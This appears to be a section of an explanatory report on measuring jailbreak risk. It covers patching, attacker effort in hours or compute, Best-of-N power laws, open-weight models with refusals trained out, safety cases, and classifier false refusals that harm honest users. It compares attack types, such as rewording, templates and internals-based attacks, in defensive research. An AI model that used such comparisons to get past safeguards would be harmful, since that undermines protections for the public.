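A patch can force an attacker to start searching again. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that retrains its models and classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. Suppose a project needs 30 answers, the attacker can use three a day, and each new jailbreak takes 30 hours to find. Without patches, one jailbreak is enough, but if a patch blocks the current jailbreak every day, the attacker needs ten jailbreaks and 300 hours of searching.

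This assumes that the developer notices each jailbreak within a day, that the patch also stops close variants, and that the attacker can't ask all 30 questions on the first day and save the answers. Clymer and colleagues argue that a novice gains little from more than a few answers a day, because the novice spends the rest of the time on other parts of the project. That is plausible when each question depends on the result of the previous step, but less so when the attacker knows all the questions in advance.

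### Attempts, hours or computation?

Testers often measure the attacker's effort in hours of expert work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but some took much longer than others. AISI reports that the time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who heads AISI's red team (the group that simulates attacks), gives times of 10 minutes and seven hours, probably for the same two models. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

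Hours include the time an attacker spends thinking, which a count of attempts leaves out. But they don't convert reliably into attempts. At the pace of the bounty participants, seven hours is about 800 attempts, while a program can send thousands of requests in much less time. The number of hours needed also depends on the attacker, and a novice would presumably need more than an AISI expert.

Computation allows a comparison between attacks that need very different amounts of work per query. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, borrow the idea of a work factor from computer security, meaning the computation an attacker needs to break a system. They tested three kinds of attack on open models, with up to ten queries per harmful request, and estimated the number of arithmetic operations. Processing text with a model takes roughly

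$$2\times\text{parameters}\times\text{tokens}$$

operations. For each attack, they then calculated the average computation per request at which half of the requests had succeeded. Against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this was 23 trillion operations for an attack using fixed templates, 39 trillion for one in which another model rewrote the request, and 400 trillion for one that used the target's internal calculations. A test that reported only "ten queries" would hide this 17-fold difference.

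Measuring attacks by computation can also make a larger model look more secure than it is. The attack on the model's internals needed 20 times as much computation against the 7-billion-parameter model as against the 0.5-billion-parameter one, but most of that increase comes from the larger model needing 14 times as much computation for every token. When an attacker uses a commercial model, the provider runs it and the attacker pays the listed price.

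Extra safety training didn't make every attack harder. In a version of Qwen3-4B with this training, 75% of rewritten requests succeeded within ten queries, compared with 98% in the ordinary version. But the trained version was more vulnerable to the attack on its internals (67% compared with 36%). A defender who measured only one of these attacks could draw the wrong conclusion about the training.

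Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, compared different attacks by the computation they used. They found that attacks that reword the request generally used computation more efficiently than those that use numerical optimisation. Misinformation was typically easier to elicit than other kinds of harm, so a single budget would not suit every harm.

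They fitted a saturating exponential to the results, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. If such a curve has a ceiling of 80% and one unit of computation gives 40%, two units give 60% and three give 70%. A power law approaches its limit much more slowly. A defender who extrapolates from the saturating curve will therefore expect an attacker to soon gain almost nothing from a larger budget, whereas under a power law a tenfold increase can still help the attacker.

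### When nobody can count the attempts

When a model's weights are public, an attacker can run it privately, so no provider can ban accounts, notice repeated requests or replace the model with a safer version. The query budget depends only on the attacker's computing time, which can be cheap. By the formula above, a 300-token answer from an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 5 trillion operations. A chip that sustains 100 trillion operations per second could generate about 1.8 million such answers a day.

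The attacker can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, which raises the chance that each attempt succeeds (p) and makes the number of attempts largely irrelevant. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems.

A developer who wants to publish weights must therefore ensure that the model lacks the dangerous capability, or that the capability would do little harm. One way to remove a capability is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI tested this on open protein models in October 2026 and found it effective and selective, but the effect might not last if someone later trains the model on the missing material. A test with a fixed number of attempts would not reveal that weakness.

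### Which lever helps most?

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* distinguishes system safeguards, which stop people with access from getting harmful behaviour, from access safeguards, which keep attackers out. System safeguards lower p, the chance that any one attempt succeeds, and access safeguards limit N, the number of attempts. AISI also includes maintenance safeguards, such as patching, which keep the other two effective over time.

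When success is rare, dividing the chance of success per attempt (p) by some factor helps about as much as dividing the number of attempts (N) by the same factor. If an attacker has a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, dividing either p or N by ten reduces that chance to about 0.5%.

Both levers have much less effect once many requests already succeed. In the power law from *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, the share of requests that withstand N attempts is roughly a constant K times N^(−b). Dividing every p by m has the same effect as dividing N by m, so the share becomes

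$$K\left(\frac{N}{m}\right)^{-b}=K\,m^{b}\,N^{-b}$$

With an exponent of 0.3, making every request ten times harder to break only doubles the share that withstands the attack.

Another option is to make more requests almost impossible to break. This lowers b, so each further attempt helps the attacker less. The defender can also try to block some requests completely, which sets a ceiling on the attack success rate.

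The table starts from the earlier example, in which 40% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and b is 0.3. The third and fourth rows keep the success rate at 100 attempts unchanged.

| Change to the safeguards | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 85% | 92% | 96% |
| Every p divided by ten | 40% | 70% | 85% | 92% |
| Thicker tail (b = 0.2) | 62% | 76% | 85% | 90% |
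| 20% of requests never succeed | 60% | 70% | 75% | 77% |

Limiting N moves the attacker to the left along a row. At 1,000 attempts, dividing p by ten is by far the best of the three changes. At 100,000 attempts, the thicker tail works as well as dividing p by ten, and completely blocking a fifth of the requests is best from there on. A provider that can hold attackers to 1,000 attempts should therefore reduce p for every request, while one that can't limit attempts gains more from blocking some requests completely.

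Which requests the defender blocks also matters, because the formula counts all requests equally, while an attacker cares about some more than others. A thicker tail made up of unimportant requests would lower the attack success rate without preventing much harm.

### Turning effort into risk

To estimate how much harm a safeguard prevents, a defender needs estimates of how many people would attack and how long they would persist, as well as a query budget. Clymer and colleagues combine these estimates in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated threshold. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this work as a way to choose the measurements and thresholds that should determine whether a company releases a model.

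The safety case starts with a red team that tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. Each tester produces a curve of answers obtained against hours spent. The developer tells testers when they would have lost their account and adds time to their score instead of banning them, because bans would interrupt the search and make the results noisier. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

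The developer then compares the extra time with how long attackers are willing to work. If a is the expected number of attackers' projects per year and D the average damage from a successful one, the expected yearly damage is

$$R=a\,D\int_0^\infty P(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here P(t) is the chance that a project lasting time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how common projects of that length are. Safeguards shift the curve P(t) to the right. If an attacker needs r answers and would normally make Q requests a day, the work takes r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, where E(r) is the time spent getting past the safeguards. The developer calculates the damage with and without releasing the model, and counts the difference as the risk the model adds.

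Suppose a project requires 90 answers, the attacker gets three a day, and the project then has a 20% chance of success. If 40% of attackers would persist for the necessary 30 days, 8% of projects succeed. Now suppose safeguards add 60 days, and only 5% of attackers would persist for the full 90. The share of projects that succeed falls to 1%, even though success is still possible. With ten projects a year, the expected number of successes falls from 0.8 to 0.1.

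An average budget can mislead. Suppose 99% of attackers stop after ten attempts and 1% make 100,000, for an average of about 1,000. If each attempt has a 0.005% chance of success, about 1% of attackers succeed, and 95% of those who succeed are from the persistent 1%. Safeguards that discourage the typical attacker would therefore barely reduce the risk. The defender should plan for several budgets, weighted by how many attackers have each.

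Safeguards can also get weaker after release as more people look for jailbreaks. In Clymer and colleagues' approach, the developer keeps testing and promises to respond within a month if risk is heading above the threshold. In one simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. That result depends on example values chosen for the model and on projects that take months. They say that their approach is hard to justify when a few requests can cause serious harm, and that a threat could grow faster than the developer can respond.

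The safety case also describes its calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Several inputs, such as the number of attackers and their patience, come from expert judgement, and a wrong estimate could change the answer more than a tenfold error in p would. Choosing a budget of 1,000 attempts also involves assumptions about attackers, but the safety case states its assumptions so that others can challenge them. In its guidance, AISI also asks developers to name the attackers they have in mind and to reassess their safeguards regularly after release.

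### What tight limits cost honest users and researchers

A low cap on all requests would stop ordinary programmers long before it stopped a patient attacker, so it makes more sense to count suspicious requests. But the classifiers that detect suspicious requests also flag some harmless ones. The final version of Anthropic's system flags 0.05% of harmless requests. At that rate, if the provider bans an account at the first flag, a user who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 39% chance of being banned. Banning only after three flags reduces this to 1.4%.

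That leniency gives attackers more attempts. If the classifier flags 10% of an attacker's requests, an account lasts ten attempts on average under the strict rule and 30 under the lenient one, so 20 accounts yield 600 attempts instead of 200. Preventing nearly all of the wrongful bans seems worth tripling the attacker's budget. The lenient rule may still ban some honest users, because flags aren't spread evenly. A biologist whose normal work resembles a forbidden topic could get three in an afternoon.

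Better classifiers can ease this trade-off. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that wrongful refusals fell from 0.38% with the original system to 0.05% with the new one, while the extra compute required fell from 23.7% to about 1%. The drop in refusals looks smaller in the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own version of the older system refused only 0.073% of real traffic. Two of the intermediate versions refused less than the final one, so the final version's main advantage over them is that it uses much less compute.

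Limits on attackers also obstruct people who test the safeguards. An outside tester who works by brute force needs about 60 times as many attempts as the attacker, and the requests look just as suspicious. Providers can solve this by giving approved testers separate access. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* provides free access to a copy of its latest model and classifiers for authorised testing, and pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. But the programme is mainly for finding universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats. A researcher who wants to measure how often ordinary refusals fail over 60,000 attempts would need a different arrangement.
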